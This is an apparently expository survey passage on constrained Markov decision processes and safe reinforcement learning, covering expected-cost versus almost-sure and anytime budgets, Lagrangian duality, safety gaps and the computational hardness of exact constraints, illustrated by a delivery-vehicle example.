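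*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) studies the setting closest to episodes. It adds up costs without discounting until the process enters an absorbing state, the cemetery, and finds that $J$ constraints require a mixture of at most $J + 1$ deterministic policies. An episodic MDP fits this setting if the state includes the step number and the process moves to the cemetery after step $H$.

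Sometimes even fewer policies are enough. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that, for long-run averages, the number needed depends only on how many independent constraints bind. If a vehicle has separate limits on fuel and emissions, and emissions are proportional to fuel, the two limits count as one and two deterministic policies are enough. If neither limit binds, one deterministic policy is enough.

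Denardo and colleagues prove for discounted problems that one can order the deterministic policies in a mixture so that each differs from the next at exactly one state. With a single budget, the two policies in the mixture can therefore differ at only one state. The delivery vehicle can carry out its best policy either by tossing a coin whenever it meets a jam, or by tossing a coin once at the depot to decide whether it will always wait or always detour in a jam on that trip.

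The two methods use the same probabilities here because an episode reaches each step only once, so what the vehicle does in a jam cannot affect its chance of having reached it. In a discounted problem, a policy may return to the same state many times, and if an action makes returns more likely, its weight in the mixture differs from the probability of choosing it in that state. Denardo and colleagues give a formula for converting between the weight and the probability.

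### Why backward calculation fails

The backward calculation relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it reaches. With an expected-cost budget, as Brantley and colleagues describe, the policy is guaranteed to be optimal only from the initial state.

Recalculating a policy mid-trip from the remaining budget can lower the reward, as the delivery vehicle with a share of 0.6 shows. By the time it meets a jam, it has burned 0.3 and has 0.3 left. Its best policy detours in half of all jams and burns 0.4 there on average, which is more than the remaining share. A vehicle that recalculated in the jam, with a limit of 0.3, would detour in only a third of jams. It would then burn 0.55 per trip instead of the permitted 0.6 and earn about 0.77 instead of 0.8. The original policy can detour more often because a clear road takes only 0.2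 of the remaining 0.3, and the 0.1 saved on clear roads offsets the extra fuel burned in jams. A calculation that starts in the jam leaves out this saving.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, recover a version of the principle by changing the limit at each later state. They work with long-run averages, but the same idea applies to the vehicle. If $\ell$ is the limit in a jam, the two kinds of road together must satisfy

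$$\tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac12 \ell = 0.3,$$

which gives $\ell = 0.4$. Under that limit, detouring in half of all jams is again the best policy from the jam onwards. However, one needs to know what the policy does on the clear road to find $\ell$, so this does not bring back a simple backward calculation.

In an example that Haviv published in 1996, a process may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states. With probability one half, it moves into a region that offers no choices, where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ with two actions. Action $a$ leads to a region that pays 10 dollars per step, and action $b$ leads to one that pays 20 dollars per step but where the process spends 10 per cent of its time in bad states. Counted from the start, action $b$ gives an average of 15 per cent, so only $a$ is valid. Someone who began at $y$ would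 choose $b$, since 10 per cent is within the limit. In the analysis of Chong and colleagues, the limit at $y$ is only 5 per cent for a process that started from the beginning.

Haviv concludes that this form of constraint is flawed. Once the process is at $y$, it can no longer enter the other region, yet what would have happened there still rules out $b$. Chong and colleagues consider the concern legitimate and add that the limit can become unreasonably loose in states that a policy rarely reaches. If only one road in ten is jammed, the same calculation for the delivery vehicle gives a limit of 1.2 in a jam, four times what is left of its share. The vehicle may then detour in every jam, burn 1.0 on those trips, and still satisfy the expected-cost constraint because such trips are rare.

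### The price of the budget

One can also attach a price to the budget instead of enforcing it directly. For a price $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrangian adds the value of any unspent budget to the reward and subtracts the value of any overspending:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_1^\pi(s_1) + \lambda\,\big(b - C_1^\pi(s_1)\big), \qquad D(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi,\lambda).$$

$D(\lambda)$ is the maximum of $L(\pi,\lambda)$ over all policies, including those over budget. For a valid policy, $b - C_1^\pi(s_1)$ is at least zero, so $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is at least the policy's reward. Every $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on $V^*(b)$, the reward of the best valid policy. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda \ge 0$ that gives the lowest bound. Because the original problem is a linear program, this lowest bound equals $V^*(b)$ whenever a valid policy exists. This is called strong duality.

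In the two-policy example with $b = 0.5$,

$$D(\lambda) = 0.5\lambda + \max\{0.3 - 0.2\lambda,\; 1.0 - 0.8\lambda\}.$$

$D(\lambda)$ equals 1.0 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.7 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.9 at $\lambda = 2$. Its minimum is 0.65, at $\lambda = 7/6$, where the two terms in the maximum are equal. This is also the reward of the best randomised policy. If policies had to be deterministic, $D(\lambda)$ would be the same, since the maximum already compares only the two actions. But the best reward within the budget would be 0.3, so even the lowest bound would be 0.35 too high. Strong duality therefore depends on randomisation, at least when the budget applies to a single episode.

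The best $\lambda$ is called the shadow price. The share $b$ enters $D(\lambda)$ only through the term $\lambda b$, so a small increase in $b$ raises $V^*(b)$ by $\lambda$ times the increase. In the example, adding 0.06 to the budget per episode raises the optimal reward by 0.07. Once $b$ exceeds 0.8, the budget no longer excludes any policy and the shadow price is zero. In larger problems the shadow price may change several times as the budget grows, but it never rises, because the optimal value is concave in $b$. A learner with a small budget uses it first where each unit adds the most reward.

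If $b$ is below 0.2, no policy satisfies the budget and no finite multiplier $\lambda$ solves the dual problem. With $b = 0.1$, for instance, $D(\lambda)$ equals $0.3 - 0.1\lambda$ for every $\lambda$ above $7/6$ and falls without limit. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (2024) describes the same behaviour for a wider class of constraints. When no policy can satisfy them, the penalties on the impossible constraints grow towards infinity. An algorithm that raises $\lambda$ whenever it exceeds the budget would therefore keep raising it forever.

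The Lagrange multiplier on the cost constraint also depends on the initial state and the cost limit. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) attributes a plan's failure to remain optimal at later stages to this dependence. In the vehicle example, the multiplier is $2/3$ at a share of 0.6, and a plan computed with it may differ from one recomputed in a jam under a different limit.

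### When a penalty can replace the budget

Fixing the price $\lambda$ turns the constrained problem into an ordinary MDP with the penalised reward $r_h(s,a) - \lambda c_h(s,a)$. Kuang's soft-constrained problem takes this form and restricts $\lambda$ to the range from 0 to 1. In the two-policy example, the shadow price of $7/6$ is outside that range, so the soft learner always uses the higher-cost action. The restriction is arbitrary because the price depends on the units of cost. Doubling the costs and the budget while keeping the rewards the same would lower the shadow price to $7/12$, which is within the range.

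Even the right multiplier $\lambda$ does not determine the right policy. At $\lambda = 7/6$, both actions have a penalised reward of $1/15$, so the penalised learner is indifferent between all mixtures of them. It may always use the higher-cost action and spend 0.8 per episode, or always use the lower-cost action and leave more than half the budget unspent. It strictly prefers the higher-cost action when $\lambda$ is lower and the lower-cost action when $\lambda$ is higher, so no value of $\lambda$ makes it prefer the equal mixture, which satisfies the budget.

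The optimality conditions of Chong and colleagues show what is missing. In terms of a cost budget, a policy is optimal if it

- is valid;
- takes only actions that maximise the penalised reward, computed backwards, in the states it reaches;
- spends the budget exactly, unless the price is zero.

A penalised learner checks only the second condition. When the budget binds, a penalty can replace the budget constraint only if the policy that maximises the penalised reward costs exactly $b$. If that policy is unique, it is deterministic, so the budget must equal the cost of a suitable deterministic policy. In the example, the only such budgets are 0.2, with any penalty weight above $7/6$, and 0.8, with any lower weight. A penalty cannot replace the constraint for budgets between these two values.

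*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no choice of reward weights singles out the best policy. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place, which it must pass through to get from one region to the other. The best policy always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability. If every place has the same weight, all policies earn the same reward, including one that stays in a single region forever. Under any other weights, every policy that maximises the weighted reward neglects at least one region.

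Their remedy is to keep adjusting the price while the agent acts. The price rises after overspending and falls after underspending, and the agent treats the current price as part of its state. For the two-policy example, with expected costs and a step size $\eta$, the rule is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) - 0.5)\}.$$

A high-cost episode raises the multiplier by $0.3\eta$, and a low-cost one lowers it by the same amount. Near $7/6$ the learner alternates between the two actions, which produces the right average even though neither action alone is the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such a process satisfies the constraints in the long run and earns a reward within a margin proportional to $\eta$ of the optimum. They also stress that the policy in use when the process stops cannot be taken as the solution.

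The guarantee concerns long-run averages, so it is of limited help with a fixed budget. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\eta = 1$, the learner uses the high-cost action in the first four episodes, because $\lambda$ has not yet reached $7/6$, and then alternates between the two actions. After ten episodes it has used the high-cost action seven times, at a total expected cost of 6.2 against a budget of 5. An excess of 1.2 hardly affects the average over thousands of episodes, but the total is still over budget. With $\eta = 0.1$, the learner would use the high-cost action for 39 episodes before first using the low-cost one.

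### The safety gap

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Liu and colleagues call such a policy strictly safe. If $\pi^0$ is a strictly valid policy, its safety gap is

$$\Delta = b - C_1^{\pi^0}(s_1) > 0,$$

the part of the budget that it leaves unspent in expectation. With $b = 0.5$, the cheap action has a safety gap of 0.3. A policy that uses the dear action one time in three costs 0.4 and has a gap of only 0.1, so the gap available to a learner depends on which strictly valid policy it knows.

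The gap limits how high the shadow price $\lambda^*$ can be. By strong duality, $V^*(b) = D(\lambda^*)$, and $D(\lambda^*)$ is at least $L(\pi^0,\lambda^*)$. Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V^*(b) - V_1^{\pi^0}(s_1)}{\Delta} \le \frac{H}{\Delta}.$$

Efroni and colleagues call the middle ratio $\rho$ and use it in their analysis of learning by duality. For the low-cost action, it is $(0.65 - 0.3)/0.3 = 7/6$, which equals the shadow price. A learner that does not know the rewards can rely only on the looser bound $H/\Delta$, which is about 3.3 here and goes to infinity as $\Delta$ approaches zero.

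The price can also become very high. Suppose the cheap action costs 0.49 and the expensive one 0.51, with the same rewards and the same per-episode budget of 0.5. The best policy still uses each action half the time and earns 0.65, but the gap is now 0.01 and the price is 35. If a learner overestimates both costs by 0.01, it will consider only the cheap action valid and lose 0.35 per episode, more than half of its reward. If it overestimates them by more, it will find no valid policy. With the original costs, an error of 0.01 would reduce its reward by only about 0.012 per episode.

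A small gap does not always mean a high price. In the original example, the price stays at $7/6$ as $b$ falls towards 0.2, because the reward still to be gained shrinks along with the gap. At exactly 0.2, the gap is zero and only the cheap action is valid. Any price of at least $7/6$ then solves the dual problem, so the price has no upper limit.

Mixing policies gives a general bound on the reward lost to caution in terms of the gap $\Delta$. Suppose a learner lowers its limit from $b$ to $b - \varepsilon$ to allow for errors, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than $\Delta$. It can meet the lower limit by following $\pi^0$ with probability $\varepsilon/\Delta$ and otherwise following the best policy that meets the original limit. This reduces its expected reward by at most $\varepsilon H/\Delta$. With one-step episodes and a safety margin of 0.03, the loss is at most 0.1 per episode if the gap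 is 0.3. If the gap is 0.03, the bound allows a loss of the whole reward.

A smaller gap also makes it harder to establish that even one policy is valid, because the number of observations needed grows like $1/\Delta^2$. At the same 95 per cent level, a gap of 0.3 needs 21 observations and a gap of 0.01 needs about 18,500. Until then, a learner using a pessimistic estimate may reject even the low-cost action. Even if the learner has a known safe policy to follow in the meantime, its regret bound grows as the gap shrinks.

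## When the cost actually incurred must stay within budget

An expected-cost budget limits only the average cost. The delivery vehicle that detours in every jam uses an average of 0.75 units of fuel per trip, but it uses 1.0 whenever the road is jammed, so with a 0.8-unit tank it runs out on half its trips. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that a car cannot run on expected fuel. In such cases, the limit has to apply to the cost the learner actually incurs.

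### Which cost, and over what period

Authors use the word "hard" for several different constraints. These differ in whether the limit applies to expected or realised cost, and in whether it covers one step, one episode or the whole of learning. Let $z_h$ be the cost the learner actually incurs at step $h$, and let $Z_t = z_1 + \dots + z_t$ be the running total. The expected cost $C_1^\pi(s_1)$ defined earlier is the expected value of $Z_H$. Given a budget $b$ per episode, a limit $d$ per step and a tolerated probability $\delta$, the main constraints on one episode are as follows.

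| Constraint | Condition | Smallest limit that permits a detour in every jam |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[Z_H] \le b$ | 0.75 |
| Chance | $\Pr[Z_H > b] \le \delta$ | 0.5 if $\delta$ is at least 1/2, otherwise 1.0 |
| Almost sure | $\Pr[Z_H \le b] = 1$ | 1.0 |
| Anytime | $\Pr[Z_t \le b \text{ for every } t \le H] = 1$ | 1.0 |
| Per step | $\Pr[z_h \le d \text{ for every } h \le H] = 1$ | 0.7 |

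Adding up the costs of all episodes and replacing $b$ with $B$ extends the same conditions to the whole learning period. Kuang's Definition 2 limits expected cost over that period, while the stopping rule in UCB-HCQ limits realised cost.

"Almost surely" means "with probability 1". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the almost-sure constraint for discounted costs and describes it as stricter than the expected-cost version. The anytime constraint of McMahan and Zhu differs from it only if costs can be negative, as when a vehicle refuels. Suppose a vehicle with a tank of 1.0 needs 0.8, then 0.6, and then takes on 0.7. Its net consumption is 0.7, which satisfies the almost-sure constraint, but it would have needed 1.4 before refuelling. Without negative costs, the running total never falls, so a vehicle that is within budget at the end was within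 budget throughout.

Per-step constraints suit events that must not happen even once, such as collisions, which a total budget may permit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as applications, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a minimum distance from obstacles. The survey describes such constraints as significantly harder than cumulative ones. That is plausible for a learner that does not yet know which actions are dangerous, but with known costs and transitions the computation is easy. One deletes every action that can cost more than $d$. Then, working backwards from the last step, one deletes every action that can lead to a state with no actions left, and solves what remains as an ordinary MDP. The survey describes a similar method, in which any violation sends the agent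 to an inescapable failure state with a heavy penalty.

### How the valid sets fit together

If an episode never costs more than $b$, its average cost is at most $b$ as well, and the probability of exceeding $b$ is zero. Every policy that is valid in the almost-sure sense therefore also meets the expected-cost limit and the chance constraint for any $\delta$. A per-step limit of $b/H$ is stricter still, because $H$ such steps cannot add up to more than $b$. For the same budget $b$,

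$$\Pi_{\text{step}}(b/H) \;\subseteq\; \Pi_{\text{anytime}} \;\subseteq\; \Pi_{\text{almost sure}} \;\subseteq\; \Pi_{\text{expected}} \cap \Pi_{\text{chance}}.$$

Neither of the last two sets contains the other. With a budget of 0.75, the vehicle that always detours meets the expected-cost limit but exceeds 0.75 on half its trips, so it fails a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.1$. With a budget of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.5$, it meets the chance constraint but exceeds the expected-cost limit.

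The expected-cost and almost-sure constraints allow the same policies when the budget is zero and costs cannot be negative, because the average cost is then zero only if the cost is zero with probability one. McMahan and Zhu note that this case covers problems in which the agent must avoid certain dangerous states altogether. At any larger budget, the two sets of allowed policies can differ.

It also matters whether the limit applies to each episode or to the total. A limit of $B/K$ on each of the $K$ episodes keeps the total cost within $B$, but a limit of $B$ on the total still allows some episodes to exceed $B/K$.

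### What an average says about one run

When costs cannot be negative, an expected-cost limit does restrict single runs to some extent. If an episode costs at least $2b$ with probability $p$, its expected cost is at least $2bp$, and this can stay within $b$ only if $p$ is at most one half. The general form of this argument is Markov's inequality. For any $a > 0$,

$$\Pr[Z_H \ge a] \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z_H]}{a} \;\le\; \frac{b}{a}.$$

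A policy that meets its budget in expectation can still cost twice the budget in up to half of episodes, or ten times the budget in up to one in ten. For example, an action that costs 0 or 1 with equal probability exactly meets an expected-cost budget of 0.5, but half the time it costs twice that. Small overruns can be more frequent. An action that costs 0.51 with probability 98 per cent and otherwise nothing exceeds the same budget almost every time, although its expected cost is just under 0.5.

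When one total budget covers many episodes, the realised cost usually differs from the expected cost by only a small fraction. If a learner takes the action that costs 0 or 1 in 100 episodes with a total budget of 50, it has a 46 per cent chance of exceeding the budget but a less than 2 per cent chance of spending more than 60. Costs do not average out in this way when the budget applies to each episode separately.

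Markov's inequality can also turn an expected-cost limit into a chance constraint. If the expected cost is at most $\delta b$, the probability of spending $b$ or more is at most $\delta$. But this limit can be much stricter than necessary. With a tank of 1.0, every policy of the delivery vehicle stays within the tank on every trip. Using the inequality to guarantee this with 95 per cent probability would require an expected cost of at most 0.05, and even the vehicle that always waits burns 0.45.

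*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on humanoid and aerial robots, uses a more suitable cost. Over $n$ time steps, each unsafe state costs $1 - \delta/n$ and each safe state costs $-\delta/n$. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, and so is the probability that any unsafe step occurs. With discounting, this holds up to an error that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. The converse is false. A robot that enters an unsafe region in 1 per cent of its runs and stays there for ten steps has an expected 0.1 unsafe steps per run. With $\delta = 0.05$, it satisfies the chance constraint but fails the expected-cost condition.

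### When overspending ends the episode

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, study a model in which an episode ends after $H$ steps, or earlier if its realised cost exceeds the budget. The next episode starts with a full budget, as when a player loses all health in a game and starts again. They call this reinforcement learning with knapsack constraints and give two small examples, both with a budget of 0.5, to show why a learner that considers only expected cost does badly.

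In the first example, the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one. It receives the reward one step later, and only if the episode is still running.

| Action | Cost | Reward if the episode continues | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both actions have an expected cost of 0.5. A learner that enforces the budget only on average therefore considers both valid and settles on the risky one, which appears to earn 0.8. In fact half of its episodes end without a reward. It loses 0.1 per episode compared with the safe action, and because its estimates are correct, more data does not help. Chen and colleagues expect this outcome from the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues and of Brantley and colleagues, with regret that grows without limit. (The example requires that an episode continue when exactly nothing is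 left of the budget. The value equation that Chen and colleagues print sets the value to zero in that case, which would make the safe action worthless.)

In the second example, the learner's first action is forced and costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the episode continues, the learner can then take an action that costs nothing and earns 0.5, or one that costs 0.5 and earns 1. With the printed numbers, a first cost of 1 ends the episode, so every learner that reaches the choice has a remaining budget of 0.5 and should take the action that costs 0.5. The right action therefore does not depend on the remaining budget, although Chen and colleagues present the example as a case where it does.

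The example works if the first cost is 0 or 0.5 instead. A learner with a remaining budget of 0.5 should take the costly action, which earns 1, and a learner with nothing left should take the zero-cost action, which earns 0.5. This earns 0.75 on average. A policy that has no access to the remaining budget averages only 0.5, whether it always takes the zero-cost action, always takes the costly one (earning 1 in half of all episodes and nothing in the rest), or randomises between the two.

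McMahan and Zhu object that this model does not really forbid overspending. The learner keeps whatever it earned before the episode ended, so the risk may be worth taking. In the first example, if the safe action earned 0.3 instead of 0.5, the risky action, worth 0.4, would be better, and the best policy would exceed the budget in half of all episodes. That is reasonable in a game where overspending only forfeits later rewards, but less suitable for a vehicle that has to be towed when it exceeds its budget.

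### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The second example suggests a general remedy, which is to treat the remaining budget as part of the state. McMahan and Zhu use it to enforce the anytime constraint exactly. They record the accumulated cost, but recording the remaining budget $x$ amounts to the same thing. The method has four steps:

1. Start from the pair $(s_1, b)$, the initial state with the full budget.
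2. For each pair $(s,x)$ that the learner can reach, keep only the actions that cannot cost more than $x$, even in the worst case.
3. For each such action, list every pair $(s', x - z)$ that can follow, where $z$ is the cost and $s'$ the next state, and repeat until the end of the episode.
4. Solve the resulting MDP, which no longer has a constraint, by the usual backward calculation.

If $f_h(z \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ costs $z$, the backward calculation is

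$$V_h(s,x) = \max_{a \,:\, \Pr[z \le x] = 1} \Big\{ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s',\,z} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, f_h(z \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s',\, x - z) \Big\},$$

with $V_{H+1} = 0$, and $V_h(s,x) = -\infty$ where no permitted action exists. In the corrected second example, the value at the choice is 1 with 0.5 left and 0.5 with nothing left, so the value at the start is 0.75. With the printed costs, the first action can cost 1, which is more than 0.5, and the method correctly reports that no valid policy exists. The model of Chen and colleagues lets the learner proceed and lose half its episodes.

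For the delivery vehicle, the two kinds of limit compare as follows.

| Budget per trip | Best reward with an expected-cost limit | Best reward with an almost-sure limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.70 | No valid policy |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the almost-sure limit, the budget allows a detour either in every jam or in none, so the reward jumps at a budget of 1.0 instead of rising gradually as it does under the expected-cost limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that under anytime constraints the best reward is generally a discontinuous function of the costs and the budget. This discontinuity rules out the linear program that solves the expected-cost problem.

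One advantage of limiting the cost of every run is that the policy does not need to randomise. If a randomised policy never exceeds the budget, none of the actions it might choose can lead to an overrun. Replacing each random choice with whichever of those actions earns the most therefore keeps the policy within budget and earns at least as much. A budget on expected cost, by contrast, often calls for mixing actions that exceed the limit with actions that stay below it, which a limit on every run rules out.

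Adding a variable to the state makes the problem larger, which could slow down learning. Chen and colleagues assume that all costs are multiples of a unit $1/m$. A budget of 10 with a unit of 0.01 then has 1,000 levels, and if a learner treated each combination of state and level as a separate state, its regret bound would grow by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. They avoid most of this increase by using the fact that the probabilities of costs and transitions do not depend on how much budget is left. Each visit to a state therefore provides information about all levels at once, and the learner can work out the new level by subtraction. With $d$ separate budgets of at most $b$ each, their regret bound is

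$$O\Big(\sqrt{dHSAT\,\big(\log(SAT) + d\log(bm)\big)}\Big),$$

in which the number of levels appears only inside a logarithm. The learner has to estimate the whole distribution of each cost, since the mean cannot tell the safe action in the first example from the risky one. The computing time still grows with the number of levels, and exponentially with $d$.

Chen and colleagues explain why they could not simply round continuous costs. Suppose a learner with $x$ of its budget left can choose between three actions that cost slightly less than $x$, exactly $x$ and slightly more than $x$, and lead to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. A tiny error in its estimate of $x$ changes which action is best. They suggest either tolerating a small overrun or assuming that the value changes smoothly with the budget.

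### The smallest budget that is enough

An action may fit within the budget now but leave too little for later steps. With a budget of 0.45, the delivery vehicle can leave the depot at a cost of 0.3, but if the road turns out to be clear, it needs another 0.2 and has only 0.15 left. The backward calculation accounts for this because the value of $-\infty$ on the clear road carries over to the depot.

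Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, find the dead ends separately, without considering rewards. In their model, each transition causes either one unit of damage or none, and the agent may suffer only a fixed number of units before it reaches a final state. They too show that the agent may need to know more than its current state to act optimally. In their example, going left earns a reward but causes damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left until it has used up the permitted damage and then goes right. A policy that ignores past damage might go left too often if it has any chance of going left, so the only valid policy that ignores past damage goes right immediately.

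They define the minimal budget $k^*(s,a)$ as the smallest number of units with which the agent can take action $a$ in state $s$ and still be certain of staying within budget afterwards. It satisfies

$$k^*(s,a) = \max_{s' \text{ possible}} \Big[ w(s,a,s') + \min_{a'} k^*(s',a') \Big],$$

where $w(s,a,s')$ is 1 if the move to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The maximum is there because the agent does not control what happens next and has to prepare for the worst case. The minimum is there because it does control its next action and can choose the least demanding one.

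Take a vehicle that can reach its destination by a main road or a mountain road.

| State | Action | Possible outcome | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Main road | Arrival | 0 |
| Depot | Mountain road | Arrival (99 per cent) | 0 |
| Depot | Mountain road | Rockfall (1 per cent) | 1 |
| Rockfall | Drive on | Arrival | 1 |

The calculation starts with all minimal budgets at zero and applies the recursion repeatedly. The first pass gives 1 for driving on after a rockfall and 1 for the mountain road. The second pass raises the mountain road's minimal budget to $1 + 1 = 2$, and a third changes nothing. The main road's minimal budget stays at zero. With a budget of one unit, the vehicle must take the main road, although the mountain road would exceed the budget only once in a hundred trips and causes 0.02 units of damage on average. The calculation has to start from zero because adding the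 same constant to every minimal budget gives another solution of the equation. Castellano and colleagues prove that starting from zero gives the correct one.

A policy that acts on the current state and remaining budget is then valid exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds what is left. The same recursion works for costs of any size in an episode of fixed length. For the delivery vehicle, the minimal budget at the depot is $0.3 + \max\{0.2,\, \min\{0.1, 0.7\}\} = 0.5$, which is where valid policies first appear in the almost-sure column of the table above.

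The recursion depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. This makes learning easier in one respect, because the learner does not need an accurate estimate of the 1 per cent chance of a rockfall. But it does need to know that rockfalls can happen, and after 100 trips on the mountain road there is still a 37 per cent chance that it has never seen one.

### Why exact limits are hard to compute

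The remaining budget can take a very large number of values. If each of 20 steps has an optional action with its own cost, there are up to $2^{20}$ possible totals for what the learner has spent, about a million, and each further step doubles that maximum. McMahan and Zhu prove that, in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an optimal policy that stays within the budget unless P = NP.

Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item becomes a step with two actions, taking the item or leaving it. Taking an item earns a reward equal to its value and incurs a cost equal to its weight, and the budget is the weight limit. Finding the best valid policy therefore solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If an algorithm could do this in time that grew only polynomially with the size of the problem,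 it would also provide fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The result holds even with a single state, two actions and no randomness.

McMahan and Zhu write in their abstract that finding a policy that respects the limit and earns nearly the best reward is also NP-hard in general, but their theorem requires at least two budgets. The problem is hard in that case because even finding a valid policy is hard. Suppose that at each step a worker has to load a parcel onto one of two lorries, each with a capacity of exactly half the total weight. A valid policy exists only if the parcels can be split into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether they can is NP-hard.

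With a single budget, the minimal-budget recursion finds a valid policy quickly, and only finding the best one is hard. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best deterministic policy, in time polynomial in the problem size and the required accuracy. It covers anytime, almost-sure and expected-cost constraints. The two-budget theorem is therefore less discouraging than the abstract makes it sound.

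Exact solutions are also feasible when costs are coarse. The running time of McMahan and Zhu's method is proportional to the number of different total costs that can occur. If each of 20 steps costs a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1, there are at most 2,001 totals instead of a million. More generally, the time stays polynomial if the number of budgets is fixed and the number of digits needed to write a cost grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. McMahan and Zhu remark that real computers store numbers with fixed precision, so their method is always polynomial in practice, though it can still be prohibitively slow.

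Under the same condition, the number of samples needed to learn a good policy also grows polynomially. However, they leave open how to find such a policy without violating the constraint during learning. To rule out actions that might cost too much, the learner has to know what they might cost.

### Allowing a slight overrun

When costs are not coarse, McMahan and Zhu round each one down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$ and then apply the exact method. Over $H$ steps, the rounded total is at most $H\ell$ below the true one, so setting $\ell = \varepsilon/H$ keeps the true cost of the resulting policy within $b + \varepsilon$. Rounding down never increases a cost, so every policy that was within budget remains so, and the resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best of them.

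With $b = 0.95$ and a unit of 0.2, for example, the delivery vehicle would count 0.2 for leaving the depot and 0.6 for a detour. The total of 0.8 seems to be within budget, so the vehicle detours in every jam and earns 0.9, more than the 0.7 it could earn within the limit. When the road is jammed, it actually burns 1.0 and exceeds the budget by 0.05.

If the policy must not exceed the budget $b$, one can run the same algorithm with a budget of $b - \varepsilon$, so that any overrun stays within $b$. The policy is then valid, but the only guarantee on its reward is the best reward for the smaller budget, which may be much lower because the best reward can jump as the budget changes. For the delivery vehicle with a budget of 1.0, setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ reduces the guaranteed reward from 0.9 to 0.7.

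Such jumps hardly mattered in McMahan and Zhu's experiments with randomly generated knapsack problems. On problems of 10 to 50 steps, the version that may overspend by 10 per cent and the version that stays within budget earned nearly the same reward, even in the worst of ten trials for each length. The exact method took about a minute with 15 steps, while the rounded one handled 100 steps in about two seconds. These problems have many small items with values and weights drawn independently, so there is usually a good way to use the remaining budget. A problem with a few large costs, like that of the delivery vehicle, may behave differently.

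McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to expected-cost constraints, chance constraints and combinations of different constraint types. A self-driving car, for example, might have an anytime limit on fuel, an expected limit on carbon dioxide emissions and a chance constraint on wear. For any fixed number of constraints, the algorithm finds a policy in polynomial time that earns at least as much as the best valid policy and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. For a chance constraint, this tolerance applies to both the budget and the permitted probability of exceeding it. McMahan describes the result as the first polynomial-time approximation for chance constraints and uses the earlier hardness results to show that the guarantee is the best possible in general.

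Recording what the learner has spent is not enough for an expected-cost limit, because that limit also depends on what would have happened on other paths. In McMahan's method the learner therefore assigns a separate budget $b_{s'}$ to each state that might come next, subject to

$$c_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b.$$

When the delivery vehicle leaves the depot with an expected-cost budget of 0.75, it has 0.45 to distribute. It can assign 0.2 to the clear road and 0.7 to the jam, since these average 0.45, and this leaves enough for the detour. Under an almost-sure limit, the largest $b_{s'}$ counts instead of the average, so the jam gets at most 0.45 and the vehicle has to wait. Because the algorithm chooses both budgets together, it avoids the difficulty that Chong and colleagues faced in finding the limit in a jam. Choosing the budgets is a kind of knapsack problem, which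 McMahan solves approximately by going through the possible next states one at a time and rounding the running total.

### Budget tracking when the limit is on expected cost

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a simpler rule to divide an expected-cost budget. They want to train agents on recorded data with standard algorithms and no Lagrange multiplier to adjust during training. They estimate $V_C^*(s)$, the lowest expected future cost from state $s$, and $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected cost if the agent starts with action $a$. An agent with a budget of $x$ may take only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a) \le x$. They call this budget-conditioned reachability. Reachability analysis is the study of the states from which a system can remain safe, and most earlier work of this kind covered only whether an agent could avoid unsafe states altogether.

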